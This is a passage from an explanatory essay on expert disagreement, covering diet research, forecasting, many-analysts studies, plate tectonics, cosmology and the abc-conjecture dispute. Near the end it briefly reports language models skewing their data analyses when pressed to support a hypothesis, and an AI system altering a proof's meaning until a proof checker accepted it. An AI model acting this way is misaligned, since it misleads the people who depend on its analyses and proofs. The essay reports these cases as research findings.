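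Diet records are also poor. *Using Intake Biomarkers to Evaluate the Extent of Dietary Misreporting in a Large Sample of Adults* (Subar et al., 2003) compared what people said they ate with the energy their bodies used. Men underreported their energy intake by 31–36% on a food questionnaire. Even random errors make a food's effect look smaller. In a simple linear model, the estimated effect shrinks to V / (V + E) of its true size, where V is the variance of people's true intake and E is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, the estimate is half the true effect. Systematic errors, such as heavier people leaving out more of what they eat, can bias the estimate in either direction.

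Researchers analysing these records must then choose which people to include, which statistical model to use and which other habits to correct for. Ten such choices with two options each allow 1,024 different analyses.

In *Grilling the data* (2024), Wang, Pitre, Zeraatkar and colleagues measured how much these choices affect the results. They collected the methods used in earlier studies of red meat, worked out which combinations were defensible, and ran about 1,200 of them on a US health survey linked to death records. They expressed each result as a hazard ratio, which compares death rates at higher and lower intakes of meat. A ratio above 1 means that people who ate more meat died at a higher rate.

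The median ratio was 0.94, so a typical analysis linked unprocessed red meat to slightly fewer deaths. The middle half of the results ran from 0.83 to 1.05. Only 48 analyses were statistically significant; 40 linked meat to lower mortality and 8 to higher. If meat had no effect and the usual 5% threshold applied, chance alone would produce about 60 significant results out of 1,200.

A researcher convinced that red meat is deadly and another convinced that it is good for us could each have found a defensible analysis to publish. That doesn't prove red meat is harmless. The survey interviewed people between 2007 and 2014, which leaves a fairly short time for slow diseases to appear, and all 1,200 analyses share any errors in its diet records. Wang and colleagues also admit that different analyses may answer slightly different questions, and that researchers may disagree about which ones are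 justifiable. Running every analysis shows how much an estimate depends on the choice of analysis, but it cannot supply data the survey didn't collect.

### What feeding trials can settle

Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) avoided most of these problems in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks and ate as much as they wanted. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order. The meals offered on both diets contained the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the minimally processed diet.

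The trial did not rely on people remembering what they had eaten, and it compared each person's results on the two diets, so differences between people, such as smoking, could not distort the result. It is strong evidence that this ultra-processed diet made these people overeat. It provides much weaker evidence about what happens after two years, and no direct evidence about heart disease or death. The two diets also differed in several ways, including how quickly people ate them, so scientists still disagree about whether processing itself is to blame.

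*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* (Dicken et al., 2025) reports a milder result from a longer trial in England. The trial gave 55 adults each diet for eight weeks at home, and both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Processing seems to matter in both trials, but how much it matters, and even whether people gain weight, may depend on which processed foods they eat.

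Trials and cohort studies often give similar answers when they address similar questions. *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies in nutrition research* (Schwingshackl et al., 2021) compared the two for 97 pairs of diets and diseases and found that their estimates of risk differed by about 9% on average. This is reassuring about cohort studies in general, but not about any single study, because some pairs differed by much more. A 9% difference is also larger than many of the effects that nutrition scientists argue about, including the 6% in the typical red meat analysis.

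Trials have sometimes ended a dispute. Cohort studies had linked diets rich in beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots, to less lung cancer. But in a Finnish trial published in 1994, male smokers who took beta-carotene pills got 18% more lung cancer than those who did not, and doctors now advise smokers against the pills. Feeding trials in the 1990s showed that trans fats worsen cholesterol levels, which, together with cohort studies, persuaded scientists that trans fats are harmful. Researchers could measure the outcomes of these trials within weeks or years. The dispute about red meat has lasted partly because they would have to wait much longer to measure its effects.

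### Politics, funding and loyalty

Better tests might do little good if experts were mainly defending their politics or their sponsors. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) estimated economists' political leanings from the wording of their papers. These leanings were correlated with the economists' reported results, in the direction that would support their side's policies. That is troubling because those results are supposed to be factual.

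Party politics doesn't explain the inflation dispute well, though. Summers served in the Clinton and Obama administrations, and many of his opponents were Democrats too. Economists with different politics can also agree strongly. In a survey of the Chicago panel, reported by the libertarian Cato Institute, 94% agreed that giving the president more influence over monetary policy would make it substantially worse. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) examined the same panel's earlier answers and found the most agreement on questions with a large research literature, and no sign of liberal and conservative camps.

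Values may cause disagreement in a subtler way. Another article from the Cato Institute argues that economists blame different causes for inflation because they disagree about what the Fed should aim for. If prices jump while total spending is growing steadily, someone who thinks the Fed should aim for steady spending growth will blame supply shortages, while someone who thinks it should keep prices stable will blame the Fed. Neither more data nor more intelligence can settle that disagreement.

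Money has a clearer effect in nutrition. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser et al., 2007) examined research on soft drinks, juice and milk. None of the experimental studies funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. This doesn't prove that anyone distorted a result, because companies may fund only studies they expect to favour their products. Scientists with no sponsor may also be biased if they have spent a career defending a theory about fat or sugar.

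Such motives can bias results more when feedback is poor. A sponsored scientist who can choose among 1,200 defensible analyses can favor the sponsor without falsifying anything. Hiding an extra 500 calories a day would be much harder in a trial where the researchers weigh every meal.

### Are economies and bodies too complex to understand?

Someone who favours the limited-ability explanation can argue that economists had the evidence they needed in 2021 and failed to understand it. Benigno and Eggertsson show that job vacancies outnumbered unemployed people by May of that year, as they had in four of the five earlier inflation surges since 1913. Most economists were watching the unemployment rate, which was still 5.75% and suggested there were plenty of spare workers. Reis found that households' inflation expectations also gave an early warning, while measures of output and interest rates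 did not.

But these signals are much easier to spot in hindsight. Six surges in 111 years are very few cases to learn a pattern from, and the economist at the Economic Policy Institute still thinks vacancies were a misleading outlier. A more capable economist might have noticed the warning in 2021 but been unable to show colleagues that it was more than a coincidence.

The economy may not be too complex to model either. Hazell and Hobler fed the news from the Georgia elections into a modern model set up using only statistics from before 2020, and it reproduced the size and persistence of the change in expected inflation. The model failed to do this when they assumed that people spend a smaller share of any extra money they receive. Economists have measured that share using the random timing of government stimulus payments. More data could therefore reduce some of the remaining disagreement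 about the model.

The human body is at least as complicated as an economy, but random assignment let Hall's team find that people ate more on one diet than on the other without understanding how appetite works. They would need a model of the causes to predict what the same diet does over thirty years, and for that the body's complexity and the researchers' ability would matter much more.

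## Do more able people agree more with one another?

If experts disagree because a question exceeds their reasoning ability, the most able experts should agree most with one another, unless the question is beyond everyone. Researchers have rarely tested this on experts in a long dispute, but they have tested it on forecasters, members of the public and teams of data analysts. The results depend a good deal on whether people ever find out who was right.

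### Abler people make better forecasts

A later tournament tested whether reasoning ability helps people forecast, which Tetlock's early study had not done. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the tournament in 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes how 743 people forecast 199 events in world politics over two years. For example, they estimated how likely North Korea was to test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Forecasters could change their probabilities until a question closed, which took 109 days on average.

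The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. This gives a Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

Treating every answer as equally likely would have earned 0.53. The forecasters averaged 0.30.

Before the tournament, the forecasters took several reasoning tests, including one with the bat-and-ball puzzle. People with higher scores forecast more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.22, so intelligence as measured by these tests was associated with about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Several other factors were more closely related to accuracy.

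| What the researchers recorded | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often people updated their forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The researchers randomly assigned teamwork and training, so these probably improved forecasts. Updating is harder to interpret, because the more intelligent forecasters also updated more, and people who enjoy forecasting may update more.

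On questions like these, accuracy produces agreement. If two forecasters both score 0.125 or better on a yes-or-no question, each gave a probability of at least 75% to what happened, so they differ by at most 25 percentage points. If they both score 0.5 or better, they may differ by as much as 50 points. Ability therefore reduces disagreement modestly here, which supports the limited-ability explanation.

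But the forecasters also had excellent feedback, since they saw their scores change whenever a question closed. Ability seemed to matter less as they practised. The correlation between accuracy and a test of completing visual patterns fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice may reduce the advantage of ability, at least among people who are already above average. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy, but that a forecaster's record predicts it better once the record is long enough. Learning does not replace ability altogether, though. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, and that cognitive ability and practice contributed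 largely independently.

The top 2% of forecasters, whom the researchers put into elite teams of "superforecasters", also stayed highly accurate two years in a row (Mellers 2015, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*). Newer work from the Forecasting Research Institute gives some idea of which abilities good forecasters have. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Some quite specialised abilities, such as paying attention to base rates (how often similar events have happened before), predict accuracy even when the researchers control for general intelligence. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) adds that some tests may be better at identifying people with no skill and others at identifying the best.

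The tournament's training covered base rates, so the new test at least partly measures a skill that people can learn. That skill is closer to expertise than to the general reasoning ability van Inwagen had in mind. These results also provide little evidence about questions that nobody will score for decades, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, although superforecasters have views on those too.

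### Political disputes and the uses of ability

Outside forecasting tournaments, people can be wrong about politics all their lives and suffer little for it. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) examines why the public keeps arguing about risks despite good scientific evidence. One possible reason is that many people know little science and reason badly. Another is that people reason in ways that protect the beliefs of their political group.

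About 1,100 American adults took part in the experiment. Some of them saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the patients who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. But the 223 stands out and makes the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as crime figures for cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer was sometimes welcome to liberals and sometimes to conservatives.

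People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the gun question, people with weak mathematical skills were 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. The difference was 45 points among people with strong skills, so greater ability had apparently increased disagreement between the two sides.

This probably happens because people who like what the table seems to show at first glance have no reason to look again, while those who dislike it will check, and the numerate ones will find the mistake. If so, the disagreement comes from where people apply their ability, not from a lack of it. They would need a reason, such as good feedback, to check welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones.

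The result has not held up well. In 2017, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported that they had failed to replicate it. In e-mails published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their study differed from his in critical respects, including the number of participants and how much they varied in numeracy and ideology. The objection is fair, since a small or uniform sample can easily miss a real effect. But it does not apply to a 2023 study by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, which used a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Much of this research also concerns one issue in one country, as Connor, Sullivan and colleagues point out in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. It now seems doubtful that ability makes people more partisan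 in this task, but the null result does not support the idea that ability makes them less so.

Surveys show a similar pattern on a wider range of topics. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) analysed a long-running survey of Americans and found that people with more education and more scientific knowledge were more divided along religious and political lines on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, and along political lines on climate change. They found little sign of this division on genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Education seems to divide people on subjects where a position has come to signal which group someone belongs to, perhaps because educated people know better which position their side holds.

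In a 2007 paper, Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied myside bias, the tendency to judge claims and evidence in favour of what one already believes. They asked more than 1,400 university students to rate contentious factual claims, and compared the ratings of groups with an obvious stake in the answer, such as smokers and non-smokers on a claim about smoking. The groups disagreed in the expected direction, and the gap was about as large among students of higher cognitive ability as among the rest.

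The participants in these studies were all students or members of the public, and experts mostly agree on evolution and climate change. A biologist who doubted evolution would have to explain away evidence that a member of the public never has to face. Still, the studies suggest that we shouldn't expect intelligence to make people agree automatically, particularly where they have a reason to prefer one answer and nothing happens to them if they are wrong.

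### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Experts might at least avoid the cruder errors in their own subject. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 with moral problems that most philosophers know well. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. Many people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley but wrong to push the man.

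People who read about pushing the man first tend to judge the two cases more alike, though the order should make no difference. The order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities. It even influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second paper in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to stop and think about different versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less susceptible.

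These order effects are evidence of a limit on human reasoning that training does not remove, and they should worry anyone who treats philosophers' intuitions as data. They explain less about disagreement, because philosophers meet these cases many times and in many orders. Over a career the effects should partly cancel out, yet van Inwagen and Lewis held the same opposing views for decades. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also compared people with different training, so their results don't show whether order affects the most intelligent philosophers less than the others.

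### When many teams analyse the same data

The closest thing to a direct test comes from projects in which organisers give many research teams the same data and the same question. No team can have better evidence than another. If differences in skill cause the disagreement, the more skilled teams should agree more with one another.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 146,028 pairings of a player with a referee, and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

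The organisers then separated the nine teams with the most statistical expertise, all of which included a professor who had taught graduate statistics more than twice. In both this group and the less expert one, estimates typically lay 0.13 from the group's median. Teams whose methods their peers had more confidence in did not agree more closely with one another either.

Discussion reduced disagreement more than expertise did. After the teams discussed all the analyses, the spread in their leaders' beliefs about the hypothesis fell by about 40%, with no new data. Most came to accept that darker-skinned players received more red cards, but they did not agree that referees were biased. The most widely supported statement (78%) was that the effect was positive and its mechanism unknown. The records covered cards but not the fouls that led to them, so no analyst, however skilled, could have used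 them to determine whether referees were biased.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test a broader hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the results were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were near zero or too uncertain to show a direction. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that it could not be tested with these data.

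Breznau and colleagues found that researchers' expertise and prior beliefs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the numerical results. The 107 decisions they recorded in the teams' analyses explained only another 2.6%, even though those decisions must have produced the differences, since every team started from the same data. The method evidently misses causes that work in combination, so it could also miss some effects of skill. More convincingly, when the organisers compared teams with more and less expertise in the methods and the topic, the experts' results varied just as much.

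*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) had 146 researchers or teams do the same task three times, with less freedom each time. The task concerned DACA, a US programme of 2012 that protected from deportation some immigrants who had arrived as children and let them work legally. The researchers estimated how much DACA raised the chance that those eligible worked full-time. The table shows the middle half of the researchers' estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones.

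| Round | What the organisers fixed | Middle half of estimates (percentage points) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the source of data | 1.2 to 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | Also which groups to compare | 1.8 to 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | Also a cleaned dataset | 3.6 to 6.0 | 2.4 |

The extremes were much further apart. In the first round alone, estimates ran from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 66.

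Huntington-Klein and Portner separately analysed whether researchers' experience, occupation or demographics predicted how high their estimates were or how far they lay from the average, and neither found a strong relationship. The correlation between a researcher's estimates in the first and third rounds was 0.02, so the spread did not come from some economists consistently finding large effects and others small ones.

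Mistakes and careless reading did contribute to the disagreement. The instructions for the second round defined which immigrants to count as eligible, but only 20 to 25% of researchers followed the whole definition. Some wrote "16 or under" where the instructions required "under 16", and others forgot to exclude citizens. These are human limitations too, but of care and consistency, like those of Goldberg's clinicians, and the organisers avoided them by preparing the data themselves. The median estimate also rose from 2.6 points in the first round to 5.1 in the third, partly because the later rounds compared narrower groups, so the economists who agreed most closely were answering a slightly different question from the one they had started with.

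Other studies are more mixed. According to Huntington-Klein and Portner, a 2024 study of 164 finance teams by Albert Menkveld and colleagues found that higher-quality teams tended to agree more. Breznau and colleagues say the same project had little success in explaining why results varied. Both findings can be true if quality has a small effect. Experience can also make researchers more critical of published work. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction when other researchers reanalysed them, but more experienced teams found the results less robust.

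In the widest survey of this kind, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) recruited 457 analysts to reanalyse 100 studies from across these fields, with at least five analysts for each study. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, though 74% reached the same conclusion. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no more likely to match the original result. When other experts graded a sample of the reanalyses, those with medium grades reached the original conclusion somewhat more often than those with high grades.

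The type of study made a clearer difference. All the analysts confirmed the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments but for less than a third of the observational studies. An experimenter has already separated the cause from most other influences, which leaves the analyst fewer choices. This fits the missing-feedback explanation, since analysts agreed more when the evidence was better, but not when they had greater expertise. The comparison is imperfect because experiments may also address easier questions.

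Researchers can run a version of this test on AI models that they cannot run on people, who remember their earlier attempts. They can restart a model as often as they like, with its ability held constant, and have it analyse the same data afresh. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one about red cards. Independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis, even after a separate AI auditor had removed the invalid analyses.

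The more able model made fewer mistakes. With neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 5% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% of those by the smaller Haiku 4.5, though the auditor was itself a copy of Sonnet 4.5 and may have favoured its own way of working. But the instructions also strongly affected the conclusions, with no change in the models' ability. When Bertran and colleagues pressed the models to find support for the hypothesis instead of telling them it was implausible, the share of runs that supported it rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 48% of Sonnet's runs under this pressure, up from 5% with neutral instructions.

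These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist, but this kind of disagreement persists. In a pilot for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents tested six hypotheses on the same financial market data, and for at least one hypothesis the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7% a year.

### What a narrow range of ability can hide

Everyone in the many-analysts projects was already able enough to become a researcher, so the effect of ability is hard to see, as it is among professional philosophers. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Suppose ability has a correlation of r with some outcome in the general population, and that the experts' abilities have a standard deviation u times as large as the population's. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation among the experts will be

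ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For a correlation of 0.5 in the population, the formula gives:

| Spread of ability among experts, relative to the population (u) | Correlation among experts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 |

With 29 teams, as in the red-card project, researchers would miss a correlation of 0.28 more often than not. They would probably detect it with the 146 teams in the DACA study, so that study's null result deserves more weight. They could easily miss a correlation of 0.14 in either study.

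The projects also recorded signs of expertise (degrees, teaching, publications and people's opinions of their own skill) but did not give the analysts reasoning tests. Aczel and colleagues note that their analysts' ratings of their own expertise clustered near the top of the scale, which narrows the range further.

Restriction of range also affects the forecasting results, but there it strengthens the evidence for ability. On average, the forecasters scored almost the same as MIT students on the bat-and-ball test, and all of them had at least a bachelor's degree. Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 even in this select group, so the figure for the whole population is probably higher. They had proper measures of ability and 743 people who answered an average of 121 questions each, so they were much more likely to detect an effect than any of the many-analysts projects. Better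 measurement, as well as better feedback, may therefore explain part of the contrast between forecasting and data analysis.

No study of today's experts, however good, could test van Inwagen's idea that some questions are beyond the whole human species, because no study includes people far more able than today's humans.

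## What happens to a dispute when a decisive test appears?

New evidence has often arrived in the middle of a scientific dispute while the people arguing stayed much the same. These cases give a rough idea of how better feedback affects a dispute when ability is constant.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found the same fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic. But most geologists rejected the idea. They could explain the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk, and Wegener had no good explanation for what could move a continent. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak.

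Wegener hoped to settle the dispute over continental drift by measuring Greenland's longitude repeatedly. Greenland and Europe move apart by about 2 cm a year, or 100 metres in 5,000 years, but longitude measurements at the time could be wrong by more than 100 metres. Wegener mistook the errors for movement and reported speeds of many metres a year. His test was a good one, but instruments accurate enough for it arrived about half a century later.

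Evidence from the sea floor ended the dispute. In 1955 the geophysicist Ronald Mason got permission to tow a magnetometer behind a survey ship off the west coast of the United States, and the survey revealed long magnetic stripes in the rock. In 1960 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. Three years later Lawrence Morley, and separately Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, used Hess's proposal to explain the stripes. As lava cools, it records the direction of the earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. If the sea floor spreads, those reversals should appear as matching stripes on either side of a ridge.

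This was a risky prediction, because other scientists were dating the same reversals from lava on land. The most recent reversal happened about 780,000 years ago. If the stripe that formed since then ends 35 km from a ridge, the sea floor there is moving away from the ridge at about 4.5 cm a year. A reversal from 2.58 million years ago should then appear about 116 km from the ridge on both sides, and every other reversal should appear at a distance that matches its age.

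In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published magnetic measurements across a ridge in the South Pacific that were almost perfectly symmetrical. Neil Opdyke and his colleagues found the same sequence of reversals in cores of deep-sea mud. Sea-floor spreading was the only good explanation anyone had for why the lava, the sea floor and the mud all matched. By about 1968 most earth scientists had accepted the new theory, plate tectonics.

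If careers last about 40 years, only one geologist in twenty retires in any two-year period. Most geologists who accepted plate tectonics must therefore have changed their minds. They did so before anyone had settled what drives the plates, although the lack of a mechanism had been a main objection to Wegener. Jeffreys, one of the ablest geophysicists of the century, still had not accepted the theory when he died in 1989. The Soviet geologist Vladimir Beloussov also continued to reject it.

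### The steady state and the Big Bang

In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed that the universe has no beginning and looks much the same at all times. Astronomers already knew that galaxies are moving apart, so the theory required new matter to appear continually and fill the gaps. In the rival theory, which Hoyle named the Big Bang, the universe expanded from a hot, dense state. This theory had a serious problem at the time, because the measured rate of expansion implied that the universe was younger than the oldest rocks on Earth. Astronomers removed much of the problem in the 1950s by correcting their estimates of the distances to other galaxies.

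They also tried to test the theories by counting sources of radio waves. If sources are spread evenly through space, the number within a distance r grows as r³, while the brightness of each falls as 1/r². The number brighter than S is then proportional to

S^(−3/2)

An astronomer who can detect sources four times as faint should therefore find eight times as many. The steady-state theory predicted slightly fewer than eight, because the universe is expanding. In 1955 Martin Ryle's group in Cambridge reported a much steeper rise, equivalent to about 64 times as many, which suggested that the universe had been different in the past. The result was wrong because their telescope had blurred faint sources together. Better counts in 1961 were equivalent to about 12 times as many. That was still too many for the steady-state theory, but the earlier error had given Hoyle a reason to distrust Ryle's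 data.

In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that radiation left over from a hot early universe should still fill space, at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who were not looking for this radiation, found an unexplained signal in a radio antenna in New Jersey. It came from every direction and corresponded to about 3.5 degrees. They published in 1965 alongside Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, which had been building an instrument to search for such radiation. Dicke's group explained the signal as radiation left over from the early universe.

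The steady-state theory gave no reason to expect the cosmic microwave background, and within a few years of its discovery most cosmologists had abandoned the theory, including Dennis Sciama, one of its best-known supporters. The discovery ended a dispute that new counts of radio sources had already turned against the theory.

Hoyle never accepted the Big Bang. In the 1990s he, Geoffrey Burbidge and Jayant Narlikar defended a revised theory in which tiny iron needles in space turn starlight into microwaves. Philosophers can often reject a premise with little difficulty, but Hoyle's position kept getting harder to defend. In 1990 scientists using the COBE satellite showed that the cosmic microwave background had almost exactly the spectrum of an object at a single temperature, which the needle theory would also have to explain. Hoyle was certainly able to understand the evidence. He had helped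 to work out how stars make most of the chemical elements, and in 1964 he and Roger Tayler had argued that ordinary stars could not have made all the helium in the universe, which pointed towards a hot beginning.

### Do fields advance when their leaders die?

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents die, not because they change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. Of the 12,935 elite researchers on its list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. The study compared their subfields with similar ones whose elite researchers had survived.

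After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. Many of the new authors came from outside the subfield, drew on different earlier work and wrote papers that were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the stars, who do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. A star's surviving collaborators, however, sometimes did limit entry.

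A death does not make outsiders more intelligent or give them a new instrument, so this is evidence for a social cause that neither main explanation includes. But Azoulay and colleagues counted articles, citations and grants, and did not measure whether anyone came to agree, so the newcomers may have turned to different questions. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their findings to other sciences, and note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Planck's remark may describe ordinary research better than it describes geology in the 1960s.

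### A dispute about a proof

Mathematicians agree that a proof settles a question, but they have disagreed since 2012 about whether Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University has proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the product is 2 × 3 × 5 × 11 = 330. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the product is only 30. The conjecture is that if the product is raised to any fixed power above 1, however slightly above, only finitely many exceptions remain.

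Mochizuki's argument takes up four long papers and depends on a large body of his earlier work. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing it with him in Kyoto. Scholze and Stix concluded that the third paper had a serious gap between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had treated objects as identical when his theory keeps them distinct. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but few people changed their minds.

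Other mathematicians who studied the theory also reached different conclusions. One, writing in Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, visited Mochizuki several times and eventually agreed with Scholze and Stix's basic criticisms. Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Mochizuki never proved that certain structures are as varied as his argument needs, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to argue that they cannot be. Joshi says that his own work supplies the needed structures.

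The most detailed outside examination of Mochizuki's argument comes from Project LANA (2026), an international team of mathematicians who want to check it by computer. Mochizuki calculates the size of one object in two ways, calls the calculations "tautologically equivalent", and derives an inequality from this. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram in which two routes lead to the same number line. One route multiplies a number by 1, and the other multiplies it by the average of the squares of the integers from 1 to n, which is 858.5 for n = 50. Reconciling the routes would require a correction so large that the inequality would no longer imply the abc conjecture.

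The LANA team agree that this diagram fails, but they think Mochizuki's argument does not depend on it. They read him as needing two differently constructed objects to match, a claim that is "not manifestly false" but that they cannot prove. In July 2026 they were still suspending judgement on whether they had found a gap or failed to understand something, according to ZEN University's *“Project LANA” Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026).

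People then disagreed about what the report meant. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, read it as confirming that the proof has a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said. A reader replied with passages where the team explains how its analysis differs from Scholze and Stix's. Woit, who calls his own opinion non-expert, added that the experts he used to consult have stopped engaging with the subject.

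This dispute is a better case for the limited-ability explanation than continental drift or the Big Bang. No new observations are needed, because everything relevant to whether the written argument works is on paper. Either Mochizuki and his supporters cannot see a gap in it, or many excellent number theorists cannot follow it. But a difference in general ability would not explain who is on which side, since both include exceptional mathematicians. Scholze won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, a few months after his visit. Time and trust also matter. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes a vicious circle in which people will not study the theory until they are confident it is right, and cannot become confident without studying it.

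### Can a computer settle it?

A formal proof is one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the theorems with such proofs, which now include Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model wrote that proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, before the mathematician Kevin Buzzard finished his own version. The work took 11 days and turned a 129-page proof into 13 million lines of code (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*).

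Mathematicians had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about thirty years before that. With the abc conjecture, someone must first state Mochizuki's argument exactly. The LANA team found, for example, that one of his key properties involves two objects "linked" by an isomorphism, a kind of structural match. Any two objects of that type have such a match, so the property has no content until someone defines it more precisely. Mochizuki's group has written Lean code for the final step, but he describes it as skeletal, and Project LANA says it still contains many black boxes.

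Attempts to formalise the argument have therefore improved the feedback without yet ending the dispute. Before 2025 the two sides argued about whether the critics understood the theory, but they can now argue about one specified equation. This change did not require anyone to become more intelligent.

Lean checks the formal proof, not the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof can change its meaning until Lean accepts the result. They found a mismatch between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mismatch does not undermine the formal theorem, which does not depend on the written argument. But the dispute over Mochizuki is largely about a written argument. If an AI system proved the abc conjecture in Lean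 by another route, mathematicians would know that the conjecture is true but could still disagree about whether he had proved it in 2012.

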